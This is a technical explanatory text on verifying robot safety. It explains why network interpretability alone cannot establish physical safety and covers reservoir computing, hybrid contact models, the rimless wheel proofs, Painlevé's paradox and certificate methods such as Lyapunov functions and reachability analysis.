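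Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. They have good evidence that the inserted activations contain coordinates, but weaker evidence about how the policy normally works. They overwrote every movement position in two layers near the end of an 18-layer stack, which comes close to replaying the recorded commands. Without the insertion, the same policy did reach for the moved object. Other researchers have found that moving objects slightly makes several VLAs fail, which fits Grant and colleagues' conclusion, but that evidence comes from watching behavior.

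### When a soft body holds the memory

In a VLA, the network does most of the processing that turns images into commands. In *physical reservoir computing*, a body does much of that kind of processing. An input signal shakes or bends a soft structure, called the reservoir, and sensors record how it deforms. The output is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. Training changes only those weights, called the readout.

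A weighted sum has no memory and cannot multiply two signals together. If the output depends on earlier inputs or on products of inputs, the body must supply the memory and the nonlinearity.

Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a theoretical foundation for morphological computation with compliant bodies*, worked out which calculations this allows. They consider calculations that turn one continuous signal into another and have fading memory, meaning that inputs from long ago hardly affect the present output. The calculation also has to follow the same rule at all times. They apply an existing theorem, under which a collection of simple systems followed by a memoryless readout can approximate any such calculation as closely as desired, on two conditions:

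- For any two different input histories, the collection must contain a system that responds to them differently.
- The available readouts must be able to approximate any continuous function.

Masses on springs can serve as the simple systems. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with damping d, the displacement x under an input force u obeys

m × acceleration = −kx − d × velocity + u

Damping makes the effect of any push die away, which gives the spring its fading memory. The effect dies away at different rates in springs with different stiffness and damping, so together they can distinguish input histories that a single spring could not.

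These springs are linear, so the readout in this version has to be a small neural network. Hauser and colleagues then moved the nonlinearity into the body as well, by connecting masses in a web of springs whose force includes a term in x³. For this second version they rely on simulations. One web had 30 masses and 78 springs, and its output was

y = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + w₇₈l₇₈

where each l is the current length of a spring. They fitted the weights by linear regression.

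The web first had to turn a desired figure-eight path for a two-jointed robot arm into torques for the arm's joints. The researchers generated 400 random webs, and even the worst had a mean squared error below 0.001. Linear regression on the desired position alone, with no web, failed. When they gave every spring in the best web the same properties, the error became 7,600 times as large. The same web could also imitate three other nonlinear systems at once, with a separate set of weights for each. The theory does not determine how large a body a particular task requires, and this web learned only one path at one speed.

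In *Information processing via physical soft body* (2015), Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues tried the idea with a real silicone arm, 44.7 cm long, hanging in a tank of water. A motor swung the base from side to side, following the input signal, and ten sensors measured how the arm bent. Each output was a weighted sum of the ten readings and a constant, so it had 11 trained weights.

The arm's tasks were standard tests called NARMA, in which each new value depends on earlier values and inputs. The researchers used versions that reach back 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, with a step of about 0.03 seconds. After letting the arm settle, they trained the weights on 5,000 steps and tested them on the next 5,000. They ran 20 trials at each of seven input speeds.

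The arm was more accurate than linear regression on the raw input in every task at every speed. The gap could be small for the two-step version. In one trial, the arm's error was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the regression's was 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The arm became less accurate as the tasks required longer memory. A simulated reservoir with ten artificial neurons and the best settings did better than the arm, while one with arbitrary settings did about as well.

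A verifier who knows all 11 weights exactly can calculate the output for any set of sensor readings, but cannot tell how the output will respond to an input, because that depends on how the arm bends. For example, after a push, the stretch of a light spring with stiffness k and damping d decays as e^(−kt/d). If k/d is 2 per second, 13.5 percent of the stretch remains after one second. If the material softens and k/d falls to 1, 36.8 percent remains, so the output depends much more on the past even though the readout weight is the same. Nakajima and colleagues attribute the arm's fading memory in the experiment to damping by the water, so the weights worked partly because of the water in the tank.

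Retraining the weights does not always compensate for the body. In *Towards Effective Physical Reservoir Computing with a Pneumatic Soft Robot*, Hebbal Manjunath, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how far a real air-filled arm was bending from the pressure in its five pouches. They used the same linear method in 36 trials, half with the pouches sealed separately and half with air flowing between them. The median error was 0.148 with sealed pouches and 0.842 with connected ones, where 0 is a perfect estimate and 1 is no better than always giving the average angle. The airflow made all five pressures rise and fall together, so extra sensors added little information. Raising the starting pressure of the connected pouches from 1 to 3 psi increased the median error from 0.560 to 1.002.

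In these experiments with real arms, the readout only produced a number on a computer and did not control the arm. Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2012) instead fed a linear readout back into simulated webs of springs, which then produced repeating movements. Their theory predicts that fading memory is not enough to produce such movements without feedback. A review, *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (2025), describes a four-legged robot that uses its flexible spine as the reservoir for its control.

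Hoffmann rightly objects that such machines remain demonstrators, not practical technology, and few verifiers will meet one. But a single working example refutes the general claim that a complete account of the trained weights explains what a robot does.

### Analyzing network and body as one system

The alternative is to analyze everything that changes over time together. In the 1990s Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, and Hillel Chiel, a biologist, argued for treating the nervous system, body and environment as coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of quantities with rules for how they change. For a robot, the closed-loop equation already gives the rule for the body and surroundings. If the network has a memory, that needs a rule as well:

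change in the network's memory = G(memory, sensor readings)

When a robot's network has memory, its commands depend on that memory as well as on current sensor readings. An analyst looks for states in which the whole system comes to rest and for movements that repeat, and examines what happens after a disturbance.

A small change to the balancing robot shows what this adds. Its original policy reacted to the current lean. Suppose a new policy smooths its readings to reduce sensor noise, and its estimate follows the true lean with a lag of about 0.1 seconds. The torque is still K = 60 times the estimated lean, and the robot still weighs 10 kg and stands 0.5 m high. Three quantities now change over time: the lean, the speed of the lean and the smoothed estimate.

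Solving the three equations together shows that the robot returns to upright only if the damping in its ankle is above about 5.8 N·m per radian per second. With damping of 5, each correction comes slightly too late and the robot sways more and more widely until it falls. With damping of 10, the swaying dies out. Without the lag, any positive damping would be enough. The minimum of 5.8 depends on both the network and the ankle, so it can't be found by examining either one alone.

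A person can solve this case by hand because it has three variables and the lean is small. If an analyst checks every combination of ten values per variable, three variables give 1,000 cases. The web of 30 masses has more than 100 variables, because each moving mass has two coordinates and two velocities, and would give more than 10¹⁰⁰ cases. A silicone arm bends continuously, so its number of variables has no natural limit. Hoffmann, who favors such descriptions, concedes that they may become intractable, and so less useful, as the number of dimensions grows.

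Large networks are hard to analyze for a different reason, even when a VLA handles each step separately and so adds no memory variables. Its commands depend on camera images, so the analyst would need a model of what the camera will see after every movement, including lighting, clutter and people. No one can write those equations down completely. Analysts have to simplify the system, and their conclusions apply only as far as the simplified model matches the robot.

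### Which claims need the body

The table sorts common safety claims by the evidence they require. Network analysis can support the first four, within the range of readings tested. A formal bound on the network's outputs can extend the claim about commands to every reading in a range.

| Claim | What network analysis can contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy represents a certain fact, such as the instruction | A probe that stays accurate on new recordings | Nothing further |
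| The policy is about to send a certain command | The network's output for the current readings | Nothing further |
| The policy registers a person | A probe that works for people, clothing and lighting it was not fitted on | A camera placed so that the person is in view |
| Registering a person changes the commands | An intervention that adds or removes the feature, with a random change as a control | Nothing further |
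| The robot never presses harder than a set force | The commanded position or torque | Mass, speed, stiffness, motor limits and the surface it touches |
| The robot stays upright | How the commands respond to readings | Mass, height, damping, sensors and floor |
| The robot stops within a set distance | The time from image to stop command | Speed, brakes, load and grip |

Stopping distance shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Suppose a wheeled robot moves at 1 m per second and starts braking 0.2 seconds after a person comes into view. It travels 0.2 m before it brakes. If its wheels brake as hard as the floor allows, it needs another 0.1 m on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, but 0.51 m on a slippery floor with a coefficient of 0.1. The total rises from 0.30 to 0.71 m, although the stop command is the same. Someone who studied only the network could confirm that it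 detects the person and promptly orders a stop, but could not tell whether the robot would stop before hitting them.

Negative findings need more caution than the table can show. A probe may fail because the policy represents the fact in a form the probe cannot detect. Removing one feature may have no effect because others carry the same information. When Grant and colleagues removed single features, between 28 and 92 percent of the concept-task combinations they tried showed no effect, depending on the model. They attribute this to this kind of redundancy.

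Claims about a robot's goals often mix statements from both halves of the table. "Its goal is to put the soup in the basket" may mean that something in the network selects this task, which interpretability can support. In four of the five VLAs, Grant and colleagues restored the choice of task without any instruction by editing activations in the part that processes language and images, while matched random edits did not restore it. The claim may also mean that the soup will end up in the basket. That prediction failed for a policy trained on this task, which dropped the soup on the floor when the researchers moved the basket 5 cm to the left.

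Behavior alone is also a poor guide to goals. The dead trout moved upstream without any goal, and an arm that reaches for a cup in its usual place may be aiming for the cup or for the place. A verifier can move the cup to find out which, then intervene on the network to find what in it changes the target.

Even strong evidence about a robot's goal does not show how much harm the robot can do. The balancing robot's policy has about as clear a goal as a policy can have, since every command pushes the body back toward upright, but the robot still falls when it carries the parcel.

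## Describing policy and body as one hybrid system

The equations for the balancing robot assume a foot that stays flat on the floor. Most robots touch things and let go of them, and each contact changes the motion abruptly. When a walking robot's foot lands, the foot stops within milliseconds and the leg begins to carry weight.

Engineers call a model that combines smooth motion with sudden changes a *hybrid system*. Rivas and Kalies (2026), in *Conley Index Theory for a Class of Hybrid Systems*, build one from four parts: a set of states, a rule for the smooth motion, a *guard* (the states that trigger a sudden change) and a *reset* (a rule that gives the state just after the change). For a bouncing ball, the state is its height and velocity, and the smooth motion is free fall. The guard is the set of states where the height is zero and the ball is not moving up. The reset reverses the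 velocity and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, because each bounce loses energy.

### Writing the model

The state must include everything that affects what happens next. If the balancing robot's computer sends a new torque command only every 0.02 seconds, the state must include the last command and a timer as well as the lean and its speed. The timer has its own guard, at 0.02 seconds, and its own reset, which sets the timer to zero and replaces the old command with a new one.

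The smooth motion follows a rule of the form

rate of change of x = f(x, u)

where x is the state and u is the motor command. Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, close the loop by replacing u with the controller's output for that state, which gives f(x, policy(x)). For the balancing robot, policy(x) is just K times the lean, while for a VLA it is the whole network.

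For walking robots, f comes from mechanics. *Dynamic Walking* (Reher and Ames, 2021) relates the acceleration of every joint to gravity, the motor torques and the forces at the feet. It also limits the forces at the feet. The ground can push on a foot but cannot pull it, and the sideways force cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the push. If the equations give a pulling force, the foot has left the ground and the model has to switch to different equations.

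The guard for a footstep is the set of states in which the foot's height is zero and falling. Other guards involve no impact, such as the one for the balancing robot's heel lifting. The robot's toes reach 10 cm in front of its ankle, so at 10 kg the foot can resist an ankle torque of about 9.8 N·m. With K at 60, the policy commands that torque at a lean of 9.4 degrees. Beyond that angle, the heel lifts and the robot pivots on its toes. A model without this guard would predict that the robot recovers from a lean of 20 degrees, although its center of mass is then well past its toes.

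A guard can also be too narrow. Rivas and Kalies describe a thermostat that turns a heater on at 70 degrees and off at 80. In a faulty version, the heater turns off only at exactly 80. If the room starts at 85 with the heater on, the temperature climbs toward 90 and never reaches 80, so the heater stays on. A robot model has the same fault if its emergency stop triggers only at exactly 1 m/s, rather than at 1 m/s or above.

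When a foot lands, the reset changes the robot's velocities but not its position. It also swaps the labels of the legs, since the swinging leg now carries the weight. Reher and Ames warn that real impacts take time and that feet sometimes slip, and they call better impact models an open problem. Simple resets have still been good enough for design. The humanoid DURUS walked for more than five hours without stopping, using a gait designed with this kind of model. This result is good evidence that the gait and its controller work in combination, but it does not bound the error in any single impact.

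The analyst must also specify the unsafe states and the ranges of uncertain body parameters. For the balancing robot, the unsafe set could be every lean beyond 11.5 degrees, and the total mass could range from 10 to 12 kg. The analyst must then prove that, for any mass in that range, the robot never enters the unsafe set from any permitted starting state.

In *Particle Traces for Detecting Divergent Robot Behavior*, Zapolsky and Drumwright (2016) list many uncertain parameters for a four-legged robot, including the length, thickness and density of the leg segments, the direction of each joint's axis, the friction and softness of the ground, the delay in the controller and the noise in each sensor. They simulated the robot at a curb 3 cm high, with many random variations of these parameters. Every version hit the curb with a planned step height of 2 cm and cleared it with 4 cm. With 3 cm,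 some versions cleared it and others hit it, and the two groups then moved quite differently.

Small errors in the body therefore matter most where the robot only just meets or misses a guard. Zapolsky and Drumwright found the same pattern in a simulated passive walker. They made 400 versions by varying 15 parameters, typically by about 5 percent. Falls clustered around 2 and 8 seconds, usually when a foot scuffed the ground. Sampling like this finds failures with little computation, but 400 successes would not prove that every version in the range stays up, which is what a proof has to show.

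### A wheel with spokes and no rim

The *rimless wheel* is simple enough for a proof by hand. It is a hub with evenly spaced spokes that rolls downhill, landing on one spoke after another. McGeer used it to explain passive walking, since each spoke acts like a leg that is always in the right place for the next step. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) derives the wheel's motion by assuming that all the mass m is at the hub, the spokes have length l, the standing spoke does not slip, impacts are instantaneous and do not bounce, and the old spoke leaves the ground as the new one lands.

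Let α be the angle between neighboring spokes, φ the slope of the ground, and θ the angle of the standing spoke from vertical, counted as positive downhill. Between impacts the wheel is an upside-down pendulum:

l × angular acceleration = g sin θ

Each step starts at θ = φ − α/2 and ends at the guard, θ = φ + α/2, where the next spoke touches the ground. With spokes 45 degrees apart and a slope of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the standing spoke swings from 16.8 degrees behind vertical to 28.2 degrees in front of it.

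Just before the impact, the hub moves at speed v, perpendicular to the old spoke. Afterward, it can only move perpendicular to the new one, so the impact removes the velocity component along the new spoke and leaves a speed of v cos α. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the reset multiplies it by cos²α, which is one half when α is 45 degrees.

Gravity then restores some energy. From one impact to the next, the hub travels the distance between two neighboring spoke tips, 2l sin(α/2), and drops by that distance times sin φ. If K is the kinetic energy just before one impact and K′ the kinetic energy just before the next,

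K′ = cos²(α) K + 2mgl sin(α/2) sin(φ)

*Stability Principle Underlying Passive Dynamic Walking of Rimless Wheel* (Asano, 2026) uses this formula to show that K settles at a single value, the energy restored per step divided by 1 − cos²α. For m = 1 kg and l = 1 m on the 0.1-radian slope, the hub drops 7.6 cm per step, which restores 0.75 J, so K settles at 1.50 J. Any difference from 1.50 J halves at every step, so a wheel that starts at 4.32 J has 2.91 J at the next impact, then 2.20, 1.85 and 1.68 J.

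The formula is an example of a *Poincaré return map*, a rule that takes the state at one event to the state at the next event of the same kind. The map reduces continuous motion to a sequence of numbers, and a repeating gait becomes a value that the map leaves unchanged. For most machines nobody can write the map as a formula, but Tedrake explains that a simulator can sample it. The analyst changes the state slightly, simulates one step and checks whether the change has shrunk. This test only covers small disturbances, whereas a safety claim needs a known range of starting states. The rimless wheel's map is simple enough to provide that range.

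### Proving that the wheel keeps rolling

The formula holds only if the wheel completes its step without leaving the ground. To complete the step, the hub has to pass over the top of its arc. On the 0.1-radian slope, it starts 4.25 cm below the top and needs 0.417 J to get there. The impact leaves it with only half of K, so K must be more than 0.834 J.

If the wheel rolls too fast, the standing spoke lifts off. The hub moves in a circle around the foot of the spoke, and only gravity can hold it on that circle, because the ground cannot pull. Contact therefore requires

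2K/l ≤ mg cos θ

where K is the kinetic energy at that moment. The condition is hardest to meet at the end of the step, when the wheel is fastest after the top and the spoke leans farthest. So K just before impact can be at most ½mgl cos(α/2 + φ), which is 4.32 J.

The map is a rising straight line, so it sends the interval from 0.84 to 4.32 J to the interval from 1.17 to 2.91 J, which lies inside the first. A wheel that starts in the first interval is therefore still in it at the next impact and at every later one. The first interval is a *forward-invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. A wheel that starts there can neither stall nor leave the ground.

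Rivas and Kalies make the same argument for a wheel with spokes 0.8 radians apart on a 0.2-radian slope. They track total energy in units where mgl equals 1. Energies from 1.025 to 1.225 end up between 1.077 and 1.174 after one step.

Changing the slope moves both limits and the settled energy:

| Slope (radians) | Energy restored per step (J) | Settled K (J) | K needed to pass the top (J) | Highest K with ground contact (J) | Result |
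|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 4.43 | stalls |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 4.32 | rolls |
| 0.20 | 1.49 | 2.98 | 0.36 | 4.07 | rolls |
| 0.30 | 2.22 | 4.44 | 0.08 | 3.77 | leaves the ground |

On a slope of 0.05 radians, even a fast start does not keep the wheel rolling. A wheel that starts with 4.3 J passes the top after each of its first four impacts but rocks back after the fifth. Steady rolling requires a slope of at least 0.068 radians, close to the 0.067 that Asano obtains from simplified equations. The contact condition sets the upper limit, which Asano leaves to future work, at about 0.262 radians, or 15 degrees.

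To be useful on a real hill, a proof should cover a range of slopes. If the slope can be anything from 0.08 to 0.12 radians and can change from step to step, the shallowest slope raises the energy needed to pass the top to 0.95 J, and the steepest lowers the contact limit to 4.27 J. The wheel gains between 0.60 and 0.90 J per step. The interval from 0.96 to 4.27 J then maps into 1.08 to 3.03 J, which lies inside it, so a wheel that starts in this interval keeps rolling on any such hill.

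The proof uses only geometry and gravity. It contains no network weights because the wheel has no policy, and the hub's mass doesn't matter because every energy in the proof is proportional to it. On the 0.1-radian slope, the wheel keeps rolling if the hub moves at 1.30 to 2.93 m per second just before impact. The parcel that toppled the balancing robot would not affect this wheel if it sat at the hub.

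If the wheel had a motor and a policy, the model would include the policy's weights, but the safety proof might not need them. If the motor can add or remove at most 0.15 J per step, and its torque is too weak to make the spoke slip or lift, then the interval from 1.15 to 4.32 J is forward-invariant for every policy. If the motor could remove 0.17 J, a policy that always braked would stall the wheel, so the analyst would have to examine what the policy commands.

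Staying in a set is a weaker property than settling into a gait. The *region of attraction* of a gait is the set of starting states from which the machine settles into it. Madabushi and colleagues prove that their simulated walker stays within a set of states, but not that it always converges to the intended gait from there. For the rimless wheel, both properties follow from the formula. Researchers can calculate the wheel's region of attraction exactly, so they use it to check automated methods, as in *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (2022).

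### Choosing a model of contact

The proof applies only where its assumptions about contact hold. One assumption is that the standing spoke does not slip. Since all the mass is at the hub, the ground's force points along the spoke, which leans up to 22.5 degrees from the perpendicular to the slope. Preventing slip therefore requires a friction coefficient of at least tan 22.5°, or about 0.41. The wheel would grip a surface with a coefficient of 0.5 but slip on one with 0.1, where the proof would not apply.

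The analyst must also choose between rigid and compliant contact. In a compliant model, the foot and ground deform like a stiff spring, so the force rises smoothly and the model needs no reset. But the analyst needs values for the stiffness and damping, and the simulation becomes slow. If a 1 kg mass lands on a contact with a stiffness of a million newtons per meter, the impact lasts about 3 milliseconds, and the simulator must take many steps in that time. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) points out that the deformation is often far too small and fast for a robot's sensors to detect. The parameters are therefore hard to measure.

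A rigid model replaces those milliseconds with a reset. The model needs a rule for how much the bodies bounce and a law for friction. The usual choice is Coulomb's law, in which the friction force on a sliding contact equals the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together.

Johnson, Burden and Koditschek (2015), in *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems*, warn that individually reasonable simplifications can contradict one another when combined. They assemble a restricted set of simplifications, including rigid bodies, impacts without bounce and limbs without mass, and prove that it gives exactly one future for every starting state. This result depends partly on assuming that the contact equations have unique solutions. They exclude bouncing because the outcome can then depend on the relative stiffness of the contact points. Excluding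 it suits feet and fingers that should stay in contact, but not juggling or table tennis. They also acknowledge that in some applications the model's accuracy has to be taken on faith, so a verifier's unique prediction can still be wrong.

### Infinitely many impacts

A model ball dropped from 1 meter, keeping half its speed at each bounce, lands after 0.45 seconds. The first bounce lasts another 0.45 seconds, and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before. The times add up to 1.35 seconds, by which point the ball has bounced infinitely often. Infinitely many sudden changes in a finite time are called *Zeno behavior*.

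A simulator that moves from one impact to the next never gets past 1.35 seconds, because there is always another impact first. Likewise, a proof that the ball is safe after any number of bounces does not cover anything after 1.35 seconds, such as the ball rolling off the table.

Robots encounter this problem when they come to rest. The stalled wheel rocks back and forth between two spokes, and each impact leaves it with 71 percent of its speed. The slower it rocks, the sooner the next impact comes, so it goes through infinitely many impacts before it stops. Tedrake describes standing still in this model as the limit of infinitely frequent collisions. The rolling wheel avoids the problem because its spoke never turns faster than 2.94 radians per second, so each 45-degree step takes at least 0.27 seconds.

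Madabushi and colleagues assume that Zeno behavior does not occur. Johnson and colleagues instead change the rule for breaking contact, so that a contact persists once the impact speed is low enough. This rules out some Zeno behavior, but the analyst has to choose the speed threshold. Other simulators advance in fixed time steps and treat all contact forces as small impulses. They always get past the time at which infinitely many impacts would accumulate, but a foot that should rest on the ground may repeatedly lose and regain contact.

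### Several impacts at once

When a flat object lands on two corners, the result can depend on which corner lands first. Halm and Posa use a dropped phone as an example. If both corners land at the same moment, the phone can come to rest. If the left corner lands a moment earlier and grips, the phone turns, the right corner strikes, and the phone pivots on it while the left corner rises. If the right corner lands first, the phone ends up pivoting on the left corner while the right corner rises. The difference in timing may be too small to measure or predict.

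Robots can face this ambiguity even when only one new contact occurs, because other parts are already touching something. In a model of a two-legged walker, landing with the legs 156 degrees apart has three possible outcomes: the rear foot lifts, slides or stays put. Halm and Posa also describe a box that slides along the floor on one corner until it hits a wall. The box may stop or bounce away from the wall, depending on how the model handles the two contacts.

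The 45-degree wheel avoids this ambiguity, although both spokes touch the ground at impact. The old foot rises once the hub starts to turn around the new foot, because the ground cannot pull on the old foot to keep it down.

Many simulators use a fixed rule to choose one outcome, such as the outcome that loses the most energy. A policy trained in such a simulator may depend on an outcome that occurs only some of the time on the real robot. A proof that uses the simulator's reset has the same problem, since it covers only one order of impacts.

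### Equations with no solution, or two

Friction can leave the rigid-body equations without any solution. This is *Painlevé's paradox*, after the French mathematician Paul Painlevé, who described examples from 1895 onward. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, derive it for a rod that slides with one end on the floor. The upward acceleration of that end is

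b + pN/m

Here N is the floor's push, m is the rod's mass, and b is the acceleration the end would have without the push. The factor p depends on the rod's shape, its angle θ to the floor and the friction coefficient μ:

p = 1 + (ℓ²/r²) cos θ (cos θ − μ sin θ)

ℓ is the distance from the sliding end to the center of mass, and r, the radius of gyration, measures how far the mass is spread out from the center.

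Normally p is positive. If the rod's end would otherwise sink into the floor, exactly one value of the floor's push, N, prevents this. But the push also creates friction, which can turn the rod so that its end digs in. With enough friction, p becomes negative, and pushing up on the end makes it accelerate downward.

For a uniform rod, ℓ²/r² is 3, so p is −0.2 at an angle of 63.4 degrees and a friction coefficient of 1.5. If the rod is turning slowly, b is negative. The end would then sink without a push from the floor and sink faster with one, so the equations have no solution. If the rod is turning fast enough to make b positive, the equations have two solutions. The end can either lift off with no push or stay down with a push of 5mb.

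For a uniform rod, the paradox requires a friction coefficient above 4/3, which is more than most materials have. The threshold can be much lower for other bodies. It drops to 0.52 if the mass is closer to the center, so that r falls from 0.58ℓ to 0.25ℓ. Champneys and Várkonyi connect the paradox to the juddering of chalk pushed across a blackboard and of robot arms pushed across rough surfaces, so it can affect ordinary tasks such as wiping a table.

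Treating the contact as a very stiff spring and letting the stiffness grow without limit resolves most cases. Where the rigid equations have no solution, the contact force can rise so sharply that it stops the slide and throws the sliding end upward, as in an impact, even though it was not moving into the floor. Some ambiguous cases remain, and the results apply mainly to a single point of contact in two dimensions. For contact over an area, such as the sole of a foot, Champneys and Várkonyi say that "almost nothing is known."

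### Keeping every possible outcome

If a model cannot determine which outcome will occur, the analyst can use a *set-valued model*, which gives the set of possible next states rather than a single one. A safety proof then has to cover every state in the set.

Halm and Posa model simultaneous impacts with a set of possible final velocities. They divide the impact into tiny pushes. Each push can act at any contact where the bodies are still approaching each other, or at several such contacts in any proportion, with friction following Coulomb's law. The pushes continue until the bodies are no longer approaching each other at any contact. Each way of ordering and mixing the pushes leads to one velocity in the set.

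Proofs show that the model always has at least one solution, that an impact never adds kinetic energy, and that every impact ends as long as no body is jammed between immovable surfaces. Sampling sequences of pushes at random gives an approximation of the set of possible outcomes. With enough samples, every possible outcome is very likely to be close to a sampled one. A verifier has to allow for the remaining distance and for the small chance that some outcome is farther from every sample.

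*Lyapunov stability analysis of rigid body systems with multiple contacts* (Várkonyi, 2022) uses a similar idea to prove that an object at rest stays near its position after a small disturbance. The method treats a simultaneous impact as a sequence of single impacts in any order, so the result holds without guessing the order. Várkonyi applied it to a flat body resting on two points. Problems with more contact points are harder because, in two dimensions, each point can be free, stuck or sliding in either direction, which gives 16 combinations for two points and more than a million for ten.

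Set-valued models are also conservative, since they may include outcomes that never happen. A robot that is safe in practice can fail verification because of one of those outcomes. How much this matters depends on the robot's safety margin.

The rimless wheel on the 0.1-radian slope has plenty of margin for error in the impact rule. Suppose an impact can leave anywhere from 40 to 60 percent of the kinetic energy, instead of exactly half, and the fraction can change at every step. To pass the top after the worst impact, K must exceed 1.04 J. The interval from 1.05 to 4.32 J maps into 1.17 to 3.34 J, which lies inside the original interval, so the wheel keeps rolling. The proof fails only if an impact can leave less than about 36 percent of the energy or more than about 82 percent.

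## Proving that the combined model stays within safe limits

The proof for the rimless wheel was short because a single number, the energy just before an impact, described each step. Even a simple two-legged walker has four state variables, and nobody can find its safe states by hand. Researchers use computers to search for a *certificate*, a function or set whose checkable properties prove a safety claim about the model. The main methods use different kinds of certificate, and most become impractical as the number of variables grows.

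### Functions that never increase

A *Lyapunov function* is a number calculated from the state. It is zero at the desired motion and positive everywhere else, and it never increases as the robot moves. For small leans, the balancing robot has one that resembles its energy:

V = ½ml² × (lean speed)² + ½(K − mgl) × (lean angle)²

Combining this with the robot's equation of motion gives

rate of change of V = −damping × (lean speed)²

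V can never rise, so a robot that starts with V below some limit stays below it. Suppose the lean must never exceed 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees). At 10 kg, V is 0.055 J when the robot is at rest at that angle. If a push starts an upright robot leaning at no more than 0.21 radians per second, V is below this value and the robot stays within the limit. The proof depends on the body through m and l. Raising m to 12 kg lowers the limit on V to 0.0057 J and the permitted speed to 0.06 radians per second.

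The proof must also show that the foot stays flat. If the ankle's damping is 10 N·m per radian per second, the ankle torque in these states never exceeds 6.4 N·m. The toes can resist 9.8 N·m, so the heel stays down. When the robot leans back, the toes stay down if the heel reaches at least 7 cm behind the ankle.

A *barrier function* is negative at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never rises through zero along any motion. It therefore proves that the robot never becomes unsafe. It doesn't prove that the robot settles down, but it can be easier to find than a function that does.

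For both kinds of function, the hard part is proving an inequality for infinitely many states. *Sum-of-squares programming* can do this for polynomials by rewriting them as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Given polynomial equations of motion, the program searches for a function and for the squares that prove its properties. The result is a region of starting states for which the claim is true.

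*Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles of Walking Robots* (Manchester, Tobenkin and colleagues, 2010) applies this to the compass-gait walker, a pair of stiff legs joined at the hip. Its four state variables are the angles and speeds of the two legs. Like McGeer's machine, the walker can descend a slope without power, but only from a small set of starting states. Researchers had previously studied this set by exhaustive simulation. Manchester and colleagues added a hip motor with a feedback controller and looked for a tube of states around the gait from which the walker always settles back into that gait.

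The proof used 40 surfaces placed across the path of the gait and began with a function that works very close to that path. The program then alternated between proving that the function decreased inside a tube around the path and rescaling the function to widen the tube. It finished after four rounds, which took about 17.7 minutes. The tube allowed much larger disturbances to the swinging leg than to the standing one.

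This result is not quite a proof for the original equations. The researchers replaced the sines and cosines in those equations with third-degree polynomials, and they checked the conditions only at the 40 surfaces. They then tested 400,000 points on the tube's boundary with the original equations and found that the function rose at 104 of them. The walker would not necessarily fall from those points, since the function may be a poor choice there. A strict proof would need a bound on the approximation error, which sampling cannot provide.

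Contact makes the search harder even for small systems. An earlier sum-of-squares method worked for objects with one point of contact but failed for a body resting on two. Várkonyi later verified that body using several functions that may rise temporarily as long as they fall overall. The equations are approximations that are accurate only close to the resting position. Várkonyi considers it plausible that the error does not affect the result, but has not proved it.

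The number of polynomial terms limits how many state variables the robot's model can have. A general fourth-degree polynomial has 70 coefficients with 4 variables, 1,001 with 10 and 635,376 with 60. Madabushi and colleagues put the practical limit at fewer than ten state variables in most cases.

### A safety value for every state

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates a value for every point on a grid of states. The analyst supplies the equations of motion, the limits on commands and disturbances, and the set of failure states. The value of a state is the smallest distance from failure that the robot will ever have if it always uses the best command and always meets the worst disturbance. The program works backward in small time steps:

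new value = the smaller of (distance from failure now) and (value one step later, with the best command and worst disturbance)

The calculation repeats this step until the values stop changing. States with a positive value are safe, and the calculation also gives the command that keeps the robot safe in each of them.

For a wheeled robot at distance s from an obstacle, moving at speed v and able to brake at a rate b, the value is s − v²/(2b). The second term is the braking distance from the earlier stopping example, 0.51 m on the slippery floor. When the obstacle is that far away, the best command is full braking. A person can derive this formula by hand, but the grid calculation also works for equations that can't be solved that way.

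In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) extend the method to robots that switch between modes, such as standing and flying. Their program keeps a separate grid of values for each mode. After every backward step, it looks up the value of the state that a reset would produce. If the controller can choose whether to switch, the program uses the better of the two values. If a guard forces the switch, it uses the value after the reset.

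One test case is a simulated jumping robot with four state variables, its position and velocity in a vertical plane. The robot has to clear obstacles taller than its leg, and it can push only while standing. After takeoff, no command can prevent a collision. The values for standing therefore have to account for the whole flight that may follow.

The size of the grid limits this method. With 50 values per variable, four variables need 6.25 million points per mode, and ten need about 10¹⁷. The results are also approximate because the program calculates values only at grid points and in finite time steps. Borquez and colleagues note that no algorithm can calculate exact reachable sets for every hybrid system.

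A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation published in 2022 gave a larger and more accurate region for the compass-gait walker than the sum-of-squares method had. The calculation took about 36 hours, according to Madabushi and colleagues.

### Moving a whole set forward

*Set propagation* is usually faster. The program surrounds the starting states with a simple shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and calculates a new shape that is certain to contain every state the robot could reach a moment later. These shapes may also contain states the robot can't reach. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the model is safe for the period they cover.

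Madabushi and colleagues used ellipsoids to verify a simulated walker whose standing leg can change length. Its four state variables are the length and angle of that leg and how fast each is changing. The proof has three steps:

1. **Enclose the flow.** The program starts with an ellipsoid around the gait's state just after a footstep. It reshapes the ellipsoid as the walker moves, so that it always contains every possible state, and continues until the whole ellipsoid has passed the guard.
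2. **Collect the impacts.** At each moment, the program finds where the ellipsoid crosses the guard. Together, these slices contain every state in which the foot could land.
3. **Check the resets.** The program applies the reset to each slice and checks that the result lies inside the starting ellipsoid.

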